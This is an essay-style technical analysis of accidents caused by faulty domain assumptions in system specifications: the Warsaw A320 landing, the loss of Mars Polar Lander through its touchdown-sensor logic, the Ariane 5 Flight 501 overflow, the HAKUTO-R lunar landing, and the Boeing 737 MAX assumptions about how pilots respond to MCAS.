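Spoilers normally shift the load from the wings to the wheels. But on this aircraft they could not rise until the load was already on the wheels or the wheels were turning fast. The designers had provided wheel speed as an alternative in case the struts did not compress, but at Warsaw both conditions failed because there was so little weight on the wheels. The worn tyres slid on the film of water instead of gripping the runway, and according to Leyman the wheels never reached the required speed. A second sensor reading adds little protection if the same circumstances can make both readings wrong.

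The people involved also relied on misleading readings. The control tower reported wind that implied a slight headwind, but its data were out of date, and at touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of 18 knots, over its limit of 10. The cockpit instruments displayed the tailwind, but the crew did not act on it. When the right leg bounced on the runway, they took this to mean both legs were down and tried to brake, although they could still have taken off again.

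The Main Commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions. It added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes, and that the operations manual contained too little information about how extra speed lengthens a landing. The manual included a warning that excess speed could lengthen the landing roll by about a quarter, but its landing-distance tables had no correction for this.

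Leyman thought it unhelpful to look for a single cause, and his calculations support this view. He estimates that the aircraft needed 3,160 m to stop in that day's conditions. It would have needed 2,745 m without the delay in braking, or 2,700 m without the excess airspeed, so either change alone would have narrowly kept it on the runway. In his discussion he gives a shorter distance, 2,510 m, for an aircraft whose brakes worked at once, but according to his table that figure also assumes that the tyres did not slide.

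His analysis also shows that the braking logic works only on the assumption that pilots land at no more than about 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed them to add 15 knots in windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots, but Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left 3. A gust could easily use up 3 knots. Flight 2904 was about 29 knots too fast as it came over the runway.

The later A330 and A340 use a better rule, counting as landed when one main leg and the nose leg are down, according to Leyman. Under that rule, the braking systems at Warsaw could have started six seconds earlier. The commission instead recommended that Airbus study a way for pilots to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency whatever the sensors indicate, since the A320's crew could not override the lock. An override lets pilots use knowledge that the sensors can't supply, but it also exposes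 the aircraft to the pilots' mistakes, and this crew had been wrong about whether both legs were down.

### A touchdown recorded at 1,500 metres

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. Controllers lost contact as planned when it turned to enter the atmosphere, and never heard from it again. The project had about half the budget of the previous Mars landing, and its managers had decided to spend nothing on work that did not directly help the craft land, so the lander sent no data during its descent. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) called the managers' decision defensible for the project but indefensible for the Mars programme, since future missions would have nothing to learn from.

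The cause described below is therefore only probable. The board had "little doubt" that the descent engines had shut down too early, but it could not rule out other causes, such as loss of control or a landing site too rough to survive. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) says that nobody can tell whether the lander reached the final, powered part of its descent, but that the early shutdown was almost certain if it did.

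The lander's three legs unfolded about 1,500 m above the surface, while it was still on its parachute. A magnetic sensor in each leg signalled when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or they might tip the lander over, so the designers let a signal from any one leg shut them down. But the jolt of unfolding could also trip a sensor for a few milliseconds.

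The technical part of the board's report, under the running title *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, describes the software that read the sensors. It used six variables. One recorded whether the monitoring program was running. The other five were:

- Last and Current, a sensor's two most recent readings, each TRUE for "touchdown" or FALSE
- State, a flag for whether that leg had registered a touchdown
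- Health, GOOD or FAILED, for whether the sensor could be trusted
- Enabled, for whether the program was allowed to stop the engines

Apart from its handling of input errors, the program carried out these steps for each leg every 10 milliseconds:

```
1. Last = Current
2. Current = the sensor's new reading
3. State = FALSE        (missing from Mars Polar Lander)
4. If Last and Current are both TRUE, State = TRUE
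5. If State is TRUE, Health is GOOD and Enabled is YES,
   stop the engines
```

When the radar detected that the lander was 40 m above the surface, another routine ran once:

```
If Last and Current are both TRUE, Health = FAILED
Enabled = YES
```

Requiring two consecutive readings protected the lander against a single stray one. The routine at 40 m protected it against a sensor jammed in the "touchdown" position, since no leg could be on the ground at that height. Neither measure protected it against a sensor that signalled briefly, but long enough to give two readings, and then recovered. The following table traces one leg with such a sensor.

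| Moment | Last and Current | State | Health | Enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | FALSE, FALSE | FALSE | GOOD | NO |
| During the jolt | TRUE, TRUE | TRUE | GOOD | NO |
| After the jolt | FALSE, FALSE | TRUE | GOOD | NO |
| At 40 m | FALSE, FALSE | TRUE | GOOD | YES |

Step 4 could set State to TRUE, but without step 3 nothing set it back to FALSE. The legs finished unfolding 4 minutes 13 seconds after the lander entered the atmosphere, and the lander descended to 40 m at about 5 minutes 16 seconds, so the false touchdown stayed in memory for roughly a minute. The health check then looked only at the latest readings, which correctly showed no contact, so the sensor passed and all the conditions for stopping the engines were met. A jammed sensor would have done less harm, since the check would have marked it as failed and the program would have ignored it.

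The engineers working on a lander planned for 2001 added step 3, which makes State TRUE only if the two latest readings are both TRUE. A signal from the parachute phase therefore no longer counts at 40 m. The correction needed no new sensor because the existing radar already distinguished the two events. A jolt high above Mars and a real touchdown could produce the same two readings, but the radar had not yet detected the 40 m mark during the jolt.

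### How long a jolt had to last

The program read each sensor once every 10 milliseconds, and the jolt set the flag only if its signal covered two readings. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could not do so, while one of 20 milliseconds or more always did. Between those lengths, the outcome depended on when the signal began. If the start is random relative to the readings, a signal of d milliseconds has a (d − 10)/10 chance of covering two, which is 20 per cent for 12 milliseconds and 60 per cent for 16.

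Tests on the lander's own legs and on a development model gave signals whose average length ranged from 5 to 33 milliseconds. JPL's board reports that most of these tests would have ended in an early shutdown. Six tests produced no signal, but the engineers suspected a faulty sensor or leg. The development model's legs had unfolded many times, so they might no longer behave like new ones. Engineers therefore unfolded the 2001 lander's legs twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds the first time, and 16, 12 and 25 the second. The board concluded that one leg would have set its flag in the first test and two in the second.

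The designers had let any one leg stop the engines so that the lander would not tip over on uneven ground. This made a false alarm more likely, and a false alarm from one leg was enough to end the mission. If all three signals had lasted 15 milliseconds, each would have had an even chance of setting its flag, but the chance that at least one did so would have been 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5 per cent, assuming that the legs were independent.

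The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second when it reached 40 m. In one passage the board puts the speed at which it would then have hit the ground at 22 metres per second, and in another at approximately 20. The planned touchdown speed was 2.4 metres per second. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so a fall from 40 m without thrust gives a final speed of √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 21.5 metres per second, which is closer to the board's higher figure.

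### What the programmers were told

Engineers on the project knew that unfolding the legs could trip the sensors, but the people who wrote and checked the software never learned this. The system requirements, written in 1996, required the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere. This was to keep the processor's workload constant, because sudden changes in it had caused trouble on earlier missions. Another sentence in the requirements prohibited using the readings until the lander was 12 m above the surface, a height that the project later changed to 40 m.

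That sentence was there to protect against faulty sensors and brief false signals, but it mentioned neither, so it gave a rule without the fact that made it necessary. When engineers turned the system requirements into software requirements, they carried over everything about touchdown sensing except this sentence. The board thought the omission may have led the programmers to let the flag change early and to see no need to clear it at 40 m.

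Even if the sentence had survived, it might not have been enough. The program did not act on the sensors until 40 m, and a programmer could reasonably have thought that storing a reading was not yet using it. A plain description of the legs, such as "a sensor can signal touchdown for up to 33 milliseconds when its leg unfolds", would have been harder to misunderstand. This indicative statement about the world would also have given programmers and testers a specific case to consider.

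There were several other chances to pass the information on. On 16 June 1997 engineers unfolded a leg in a test and recorded the false signal, but did not recognize its importance. Two weeks later, other engineers met to go through the touchdown code. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the signal, was not there. The board suggests that the mechanical engineers may not have told the software team about their results in time. It also suggests that a systems engineer who did hear of them might have assumed that the 40 m rule took care of the problem.

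The tests had the same gap because programmers tested the software against its written requirements, which no longer included the sentence. They also simulated a sensor stuck in the "touchdown" position, and the software correctly ignored it, which gave the engineers some confidence in the design. On 4 June 1998 a team unfolded the legs of the actual spacecraft with the touchdown code running, a test that could have exposed the fault. But the sensors were wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing, and the software received no signal from them, even when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing. The team corrected the wiring and repeated the footpad test successfully, but did not unfold the legs again.

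### Whether the program or the requirement was wrong

The investigators described the fault differently. JPL's board wrote that the software was supposed to ignore the false signals, but that the requirement did not specifically describe them. Three weeks after the report's date, John Casani, who had chaired the board, told Congress that the software had been intended to ignore early touchdown signals but "was not properly implemented" (Casani 2000, *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*). NASA's independent team found that there had been no software requirement to clear false signals, and gave the underlying cause as inadequate software design and testing.

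Whether the program was faulty depends on which document counts as its specification. The software requirements called for a landing event after two consecutive touchdown readings from any good sensor. The program satisfied the literal wording, although the readings were a minute old and the sensor had been wrong when it gave them. The program is much harder to defend under the system requirements, which restricted the use of early data. Casani's word "intended" refers to a purpose that the software requirements had left out.

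His description still has some merit. The routine at 40 m shows that the programmers knew a sensor might signal too early, but they defeated their own precaution by keeping a flag that stayed set after the signal ended. No requirement told them to do that. But the missing sentence better explains why nobody caught the mistake, since the reviewers and testers were working from the same incomplete document.

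Reviewers had considered the possibility of an early shutdown before the landing. After NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, JPL asked more than 50 senior experts to look for ways in which Polar Lander's descent could fail. They drew up a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, and included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. To assess that danger, they relied on an account of how the software should behave and how it had been tested, given by Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which had built the lander. JPL's board records that this account left them with no concerns. Their final report was dated 1 December, two days before the landing.

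A mistake during a laboratory test of the 2001 lander finally exposed the fault. An engineer pressed the simulated touchdown button too early, noticed the mistake and let go. To his surprise, the engines still shut down prematurely. He had given the software the same input that an unfolding leg would, a brief, premature touchdown signal.

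## Software reused in a different world, as in Ariane 5

The touchdown sensors on Mars Polar Lander could have sent its software a false signal on any flight. Other domain assumptions hold for years and become false only when people use the software somewhere new. Suppose a hospital first installs its heart monitor on a quiet ward, where the sound always falls below the threshold when a heart stops. After years without a missed alarm, the hospital moves the monitor to intensive care, where noise from the ventilators could keep the sound above the threshold. The program hasn't changed, but its record comes entirely from a ward where the assumption about sound was true.

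Let W₁ describe the old ward and W₂ the new one. The hospital has an argument that W₁ and S imply R, and now needs one that W₂ and S imply R. The old argument still works if W₂ implies W₁, meaning that nothing can happen on the new ward that the assumptions about the old one ruled out. Otherwise somebody has to redo the argument. This is easy to forget because the assumptions that made the program adequate aren't copied with it.

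The best-known failure of this kind destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES appointed nine experts to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), appeared about six weeks after the flight.

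### From alignment to break-up

Ariane 5's main computer steered the rocket by swivelling the nozzles of the two boosters and the main engine. To do this, it needed data on which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The data came over a data bus from an inertial reference system, a unit with laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a backup. Their design, and the software in particular, was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

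Before launch, each unit has to align itself by using gravity and the Earth's rotation to work out which way is down and which way is north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still in a known position. Once the rocket moves, the alignment function treats the movement as sensor errors, and its results are meaningless. On Ariane 5, the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

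The reason dated back more than ten years, to earlier Ariane rockets. On Ariane 4, the units enter flight mode nine seconds before the countdown ends. Four seconds later, the launcher begins operations that take several hours to reset. If controllers halted the countdown between those two moments, they could try again within a short launch window, but only if the units were still aligned, because a fresh alignment takes at least 45 minutes. The designers therefore kept the alignment function running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, which gave the ground equipment time to regain full control. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 has a different preparation sequence and doesn't need the feature, but the developers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common. The board presumed that they had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

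The alignment function computes a number called the horizontal bias, or BH, which indicates how precise the alignment is. BH depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. Ariane 5 accelerates quickly at first and follows a different path from Ariane 4, so its horizontal velocity builds up five times faster. The software converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off, BH exceeded that limit and the conversion failed.

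The following table gives the times in seconds from H0, the command to ignite the main engine.

| Seconds from H0 | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The units enter flight mode, with the alignment function still running |
| about 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The conversion fails in the backup unit, which shuts down |
| about 36.75 | The conversion fails in the active unit, which shuts down |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up |
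| 47 | The alignment function would have stopped |

After any exception (an error that interrupts a program), the system specification required a unit to report the failure on the data bus, save the details in memory and shut down its processor. The backup unit shut down first. When the active unit shut down a twentieth of a second later, the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

The active unit had put diagnostic data on the bus, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket veered until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage. This triggered the self-destruct system, which worked as intended. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) put the cost at 1.9 billion French francs, about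 370 million dollars, and the delay to the programme at one year.

Investigators could be much surer of these events than of those on Mars Polar Lander. Searchers recovered both inertial units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and the units' memories still held the details of the failure. When engineers later ran the software in a simulation of the actual flight, it failed in the same way. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board considered the sequence established "beyond reasonable doubt".

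### Why the conversion had no protection

The designers had foreseen this type of error. They examined every operation in the unit's software that could cause an exception and found seven variables that were at risk when converted to integers. Protecting a conversion takes processing time, and the project had set a maximum load of 80 per cent for the unit's computer. The designers therefore protected only four of the variables. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that each either was physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

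On Ariane 4, BH could not come near the limit in the first 40 seconds of flight. But the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to reach this conclusion, and wrote that the designers had not fully understood what values BH might take after lift-off. If the designers had written down the highest horizontal velocity for which BH stayed in range, anyone planning a faster rocket would have had a figure to check. The source code contained no reference to any justification for the assumption. The board thought that the volume of project documents had hidden it from outside reviewers, though nobody had meant to hide it.

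Project partners at several contractual levels, rather than a single programmer, jointly decided which variables to protect. They also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification, so the supplier's documents did not describe the flight the unit would make.

The tests had the same omission. The supplier tested the unit in harsher physical conditions than Ariane 5 would produce, but nobody tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Although a laboratory can't reproduce a rocket's acceleration, engineers could have mounted the unit on a turntable and fed it artificial accelerometer signals based on the predicted flight. The board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

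There was another opportunity in the closed-loop simulations of the complete flight, in which the main computer's commands alter the simulated rocket's motion and the motion alters what the computer receives. Engineers ran a large number of these with much of the real equipment, but they replaced both inertial units with software models. The original plan was to include the real units and supply their sensor signals artificially. In 1992 the project changed the plan for four reasons:

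- The units' own tests should already have qualified them fully.
- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough for checking the navigation software.
- Engineers can simulate equipment failures with a model but not with real equipment.
- The unit works in cycles of 1 millisecond and the simulator in cycles of 6, which complicates the connection between them.

The board accepted that these arguments were technically valid, but thought a less precise simulation with the real units would have been better than a precise one without them, since engineers could check precision by other means. The claim that the units were already qualified was an assumption about another team's work. It was false for this flight because the qualification tests had followed a specification that included no trajectory.

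### Which assumptions were false

The designers assumed that BH would always fit into 16 bits, but reusing the software made this false. The assumption was about the rocket's motion, and it appeared in the software only as a missing check.

They also assumed that any exception would come from a random hardware fault. The board attributed this to a habit in the Ariane programme of guarding only against such faults. If a component has broken, it makes sense to shut down the unit and switch to an identical backup. If each unit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a flight, and the breakdowns were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1 in 1,000,000. But the two units on Ariane 5 ran the same program on almost the same measurements, so whatever made the program fail in one would make it fail in the other.

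This assumption was no safer on Ariane 4, but that rocket never flew in a way that triggered the error. The shutdown was fatal because a unit can't recalculate the rocket's orientation in flight after a restart. Both units were still in working order, and the calculation that failed had no further use. The board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates.

The main computer's program relied on a different assumption, that everything the active inertial unit sent over the bus was flight data. To the main computer, the inertial units are part of the world, much as other programs are part of the environment of Jackson's operating system kernel. The main computer's designers therefore needed to know what a unit would send when it failed as well as when it worked. But removing this assumption would not have saved the rocket. With both units shut down, the main computer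 had no correct guidance data, and the board considered the loss of the mission inevitable from that moment.

According to the board, the supplier "was only following the specification given to it" when it made the unit stop its processor after any exception. A verifier checking the unit against that specification would have judged the shutdown correct and found no trajectory against which to test BH. In the reference model's terms, the unit did what S required, and R failed because W was false. The board still attributed the failure to specification and design errors in the software, since a supplier can faithfully follow a wrong specification. It also objected to the Ariane teams' view that software is correct until shown to be faulty, preferring to presume it faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

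### A contract for the conversion

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, classed the loss as a "reuse specification error". They found it unacceptable that a reusable piece of software came without a precise statement of the conditions it needed. They did not blame the programmers for omitting a check, since a team that has proved a condition impossible is entitled not to test for it.

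Their remedy, design by contract, attaches such statements to each routine in the code. A precondition states what must be true when another part of the program calls the routine, and a postcondition states what the routine guarantees in return. Eiffel, a programming language that Meyer designed, supports both directly. For the conversion routine they proposed the precondition:

`horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`

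A computer can check preconditions automatically during tests, so a test might have caught the error. Jézéquel and Meyer put more weight on reviewers, who would have seen the precondition in the documentation and checked whether every call in the Ariane 5 software satisfied it. They concluded that this would probably have prevented the crash. They conceded that the automatic checks would probably have been too slow to leave on in flight. Leaving them on might not have helped, because a violated precondition raises an exception, and the specification required the unit to shut down after any exception.

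Ken Garlington, who developed flight-control software for military aircraft at Lockheed Martin, disputed the "probably" in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). He began with mistakes in the precondition. It applies to a number that is already an integer, but the failure occurred while the software was producing the integer. It also has no lower limit, so it accepts negative numbers that would overflow too. The right upper limit may not be obvious either, because programmers often scale a quantity before storing it. If 32,767 stands for a bias of 25 units, a bias of only 30 overflows.

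A careful programmer could correct all of this. Garlington's more serious objection is that the precondition would have saved the rocket only if several other things had gone right. Developers who thought an overflow practically impossible would have had to write the condition down. Reviewers who knew the whole rocket would have had to read the source code, which senior systems engineers often avoid, and pick out this condition from many others. They would have needed the trajectory, which the partners had deliberately left out of the specification. Someone from the prime contractor could have obtained it, but that person might have been the one who had agreed to omit it.

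He also warned that contracts have drawbacks. If engineers test a program with its checks on and then switch them off for flight, the program's timing in flight will differ from its timing in the tests. He favoured an integrated test of the whole system, which could have found the fault without any change to the code. The board's simulations support this view.

Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, in which the unit's software was written, thought that almost any extra care in this area would have avoided the crash. He did not object to clear interface requirements, only to the suggestion that a particular language would have saved the rocket. Jézéquel published Dewar's comments with his own reply to Garlington, in which he agreed that contracts are neither sufficient nor necessary. He wrote that the necessary step is to check a component's specification before reusing the component in a new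 context. This claim is easier to defend than "probably yes", and Garlington had not argued against it.

The board's findings support part of each case. It wrote that the unit's specification should have stated the limits that resulted from the chosen design, and that stating them would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. This is close to what Jézéquel and Meyer wanted. But a limit on BH is useful only to someone who also knows how fast the rocket will be moving and how BH depends on that, and this knowledge was divided between the supplier, who knew the software, and the system engineers, who knew the trajectory. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), a press release on the corrective measures, promised that equipment suppliers would explain how their equipment behaves normally and when it fails, and that system engineers would tell the suppliers how it would be used in flight.

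### Whether software was to blame

Le Lann, who worked at the French research institute INRIA, argued that this was not a software failure. Software engineers can decide the range of a variable that exists only inside their program. But the range of BH depends on how fast the rocket moves, so someone responsible for the whole system has to supply it. He argued that if a chip had done the conversion with the same 16 bits, the rocket would have been lost in the same way, and suggested that the board would then have called it a hardware design error.

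Le Lann makes the same argument about proof. If engineers had proved every module correct against its specification, he writes, flight 501 "would have failed the way it did". He considers the specification of the inertial unit "not erroneous, but incomplete". He attributes the failure to faults in systems engineering, the work of turning a customer's needs and surroundings into precise specifications for each module. Nobody had listed horizontal velocity as a quantity that the rocket's environment shared with the computers, or specified when the alignment function should stop. The assumptions that at most one unit would fail and that a failed unit would stop sending data were also unwritten. Le Lann agrees that keeping error messages apart from flight data would not have saved flight 501, but warns that confusing the two could destroy a later flight.

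His remedy is to state the whole problem first, including the range of every external quantity, and then prove that the design solves it before anyone builds the modules. It follows that an existing design can be reused in a new project if the problem it provably solves is at least as demanding as the new one. When the requirement stays the same, this condition is that W₂ implies W₁. Reuse on Ariane 5 fails the condition because the rocket's trajectory includes velocities that Ariane 4 could not reach so early in flight.

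Le Lann's account fits the evidence best, because the missing fact concerned the rocket's flight and nobody brought it to the people who had to choose a number format. His remedy is open to Garlington's objection, though. A proof uses whatever range the customer provides, and partners who saw no need to specify the new trajectory might have provided the old range. Le Lann's method would at least have required somebody to state a range. He also accuses the board of looking only at software, which is not entirely fair, because its recommendations include putting trajectory data in specifications, testing complete systems with real equipment, and making the partners' responsibilities clearer.

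In *Ariane 5*, Nuseibeh (1997) reported that people tended to find the cause in their own field. Programmers saw a programming error, designers a design error, test engineers a lack of testing, and project managers a failure of project management. He thought they all had a point and added a failure of risk management. He argued that leaving BH unprotected was the correct decision when the main concern was processor load, but became wrong when the requirements changed and nobody reviewed it. "Correct" is generous, since the designers had not fully analysed BH even for Ariane 4. But Nuseibeh did identify when someone should have acted, which was when the project adopted the old unit for a new rocket. He also reported a colleague's remark that all these explanations came from researchers, and that practitioners were much less eager to accept the blame.

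The simplest remedy was the board's first recommendation, which was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight that the flight doesn't need. This requires neither contracts nor proofs, because removing an unneeded function also removes the need to check the assumptions it depends on. On Ariane 5, the limit on BH would no longer have mattered once the rocket left the ground.

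### A new landing site on the Moon

A similar failure occurred in 2023, when the Japanese company ispace tried to land its HAKUTO-R Mission 1 spacecraft on the Moon. Engineers had developed the software for that spacecraft and mission, but the company changed the landing site.

The lander began its descent on 26 April, Japanese time, from an altitude of about 100 km. In a press release a month later, ispace (2023) explained that the descent went as expected until the lander passed over the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high. The ground dropped away, so the measured altitude rose sharply. The software compared this measurement with its own estimate, found a larger gap than its designers had expected, and classified the measurement as a sensor error. From then on it rejected the sensor's altitude data.

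The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned for the final moments before touchdown. The software estimated the altitude as zero, but the lander was still about 5 km up. At that speed it would have needed well over an hour to reach the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then, ispace believes, fell to the Moon. A fall of 5 km from near rest in lunar gravity, about 1.6 metres per second squared, ends at roughly 127 metres per second. The cliff's height accounts for only about 3 km of the error, and the press release does not explain the rest.

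The designers had included the filter to keep the lander stable if the altitude sensor failed. It relied on the assumption that a large gap between the measured and estimated altitudes meant a faulty sensor. *Moon Monday #129* (Mehta, 2023), a newsletter on lunar exploration, reports from the company's media briefing that ispace had tested extensively for an earlier landing site on the plains of Lacus Somniorum. The assumption is reasonable on a plain, where the ground does not suddenly drop by kilometres. The new site was inside the crater Atlas, and the lander had to cross the rim to reach it.

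ispace made the change after the critical design review, the main examination of the finished design, in February 2021. According to Mehta, the company's chief technology officer said that it chose the final site only about a month before the launch in December 2022. ispace named the change as a major contributing factor and admitted that its simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the new route. The engineers did run many landing simulations, but like the tests of Ariane's inertial units, these did not adequately represent the journey the spacecraft would make.

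Both failures also involved the assumption that something unexpected meant broken hardware. As a result, Ariane 5 shut down two healthy units, and HAKUTO-R rejected correct readings from a working sensor. The Ariane board had recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best data, but that would not have helped ispace, because the sensor was sending good data and the software receiving it rejected it. Trusting every reading would not have been safe either, as the touchdown sensors on Mars Polar Lander had shown. To tell a cliff from a faulty sensor, the software needs further information, such as a map of the ground along the route, which has to be updated if the landing site changes.

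## Assumptions about people, and assumptions the machine itself can break

The software on Ariane 5 and HAKUTO-R met conditions that its designers had not allowed for, but it did not cause them. A machine can also make an assumption false, as when a heart monitor buzzes so often that the nurses learn to ignore it.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed shortly after take-off within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights a false sensor reading activated a flight-control function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. A September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (ASR-19-01), examines what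 Boeing had expected pilots to do in such a case.

The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this. It worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, and a high reading from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate it. MCAS then moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they used the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. To stop it permanently, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabilizer's motor, and then trim the aircraft by hand.

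Boeing's safety assessment had to establish how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. Boeing told the NTSB that the assessment relied on assumptions that included these four:

- Pilots readily recognize an input they did not command, and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
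- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, for example by re-trimming.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorized for the failure.

Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and they agreed with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The guidance put the pilots' response time at three seconds, according to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019). With these assumptions, Boeing rated unintended activation as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are for the equipment, procedures and training, so an assumption about people helped decide how Boeing built the aircraft.

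Boeing did test the assumption in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabilizer at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would, and pilots responded to a turning trim wheel, a heavier control column and a falling nose. The engineers did not simulate the faults that might activate MCAS, because they wanted to know how pilots would respond whatever the cause. But a false angle-of-attack reading has other effects in the cockpit, so the cause made a difference.

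### What the crews faced

On both accident flights, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the false reading set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. It also triggered warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews were already dealing with these warnings before MCAS activated.

The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October, landed safely. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told the captain that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said that the column was too heavy to hold back, and the captain decided that he had a runaway stabilizer, a failure for which pilots memorize a procedure. The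 cutout switches stopped the movement 2 minutes 22 seconds after he had radioed an urgency call. He later switched the stabilizer motor back on, but the nose-down movements returned almost at once, and he switched it off again. The stick shaker stayed on for about 96 minutes, until the landing. In his report to the engineers, the captain mentioned the airspeed and altitude warnings, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches.

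A different crew flew the same aircraft the next morning as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds, the crew trimmed it up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from activating. After they retracted the flaps, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement with the trim switches, but countered the last few only in part.

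These pilots re-trimmed to relieve the force, as Boeing's third assumption predicted, but re-trimming also started the five-second wait for the next activation. They didn't disconnect the motor. Boeing had reasoned that pilots would recognize *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, but these pilots experienced bursts that stopped and came back, which probably made the failure harder to recognize.

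Before the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had ordered a flight manual change that described the effects of a false reading and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position. The crew discussed the switches after the second activation and apparently used them soon afterwards. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the motor was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

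The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response. It noted that the three crews had responded differently and that none had responded as assumed. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that Boeing and other manufacturers repeat such assessments with every alert that could accompany the failure, that the FAA develop validated methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and that aircraft show more clearly which action to take first.

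The Indonesian investigators reached a similar conclusion. They listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), in chronological order rather than order of importance (World of Aviation, 2019). The first is that the assumptions about pilots' responses "turned out to be incorrect", although they followed industry guidelines (The Jakarta Post, 2019). The investigators also blamed the lack of any guidance on MCAS in the manuals and training, and found that nobody had tested repeated activations in the simulator (Los Angeles Times, 2019, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*). They faulted the airline's maintenance and the crew's performance too, so the assumptions were not the only cause. But the fact that the assumptions followed the guidelines helps explain why they survived, since a reviewer who compared Boeing's assessment with the FAA's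 guidance would have found that it complied.

### Why behaviour is harder to assume than physics

Engineers can measure the hydraulic damping on one zoo turnstile and expect much the same from the next until the parts wear out, but they can't learn as much about one pilot by measuring another. Clint Balog, an expert on human performance in aviation, told the Daily Herald that some pilots stay focused under almost any number of warnings, and he thought better tests could allow for differences in skill and experience.

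The same pilot also behaves differently after training or after learning that a function exists, which is why the FAA's order could change how crews responded without any change to the aircraft. Workload also affects pilots' behavior, and the NTSB cites research in which competing alerts narrowed their attention and delayed their responses.

Workload is especially troublesome because the machine adds to it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 99 per cent of pilots respond in time when they notice only the stabilizer moving, but 80 per cent do when the stick shaker is also rattling and the instruments disagree. In the simulator tests, 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond in time. In service, 1 in 5 would, because the false reading that activates MCAS also sets off the stick shaker. Engineers actually tested how pilots respond to a moving stabilizer, but they needed to know how pilots respond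 to it together with everything else that the fault would cause.

Designers should still include people. The off-duty pilot on the flight from Denpasar noticed the dive while the captain was reaching for a checklist. But a designer who relies on people needs evidence about them, and in 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but manufacturers still didn't have to use them.

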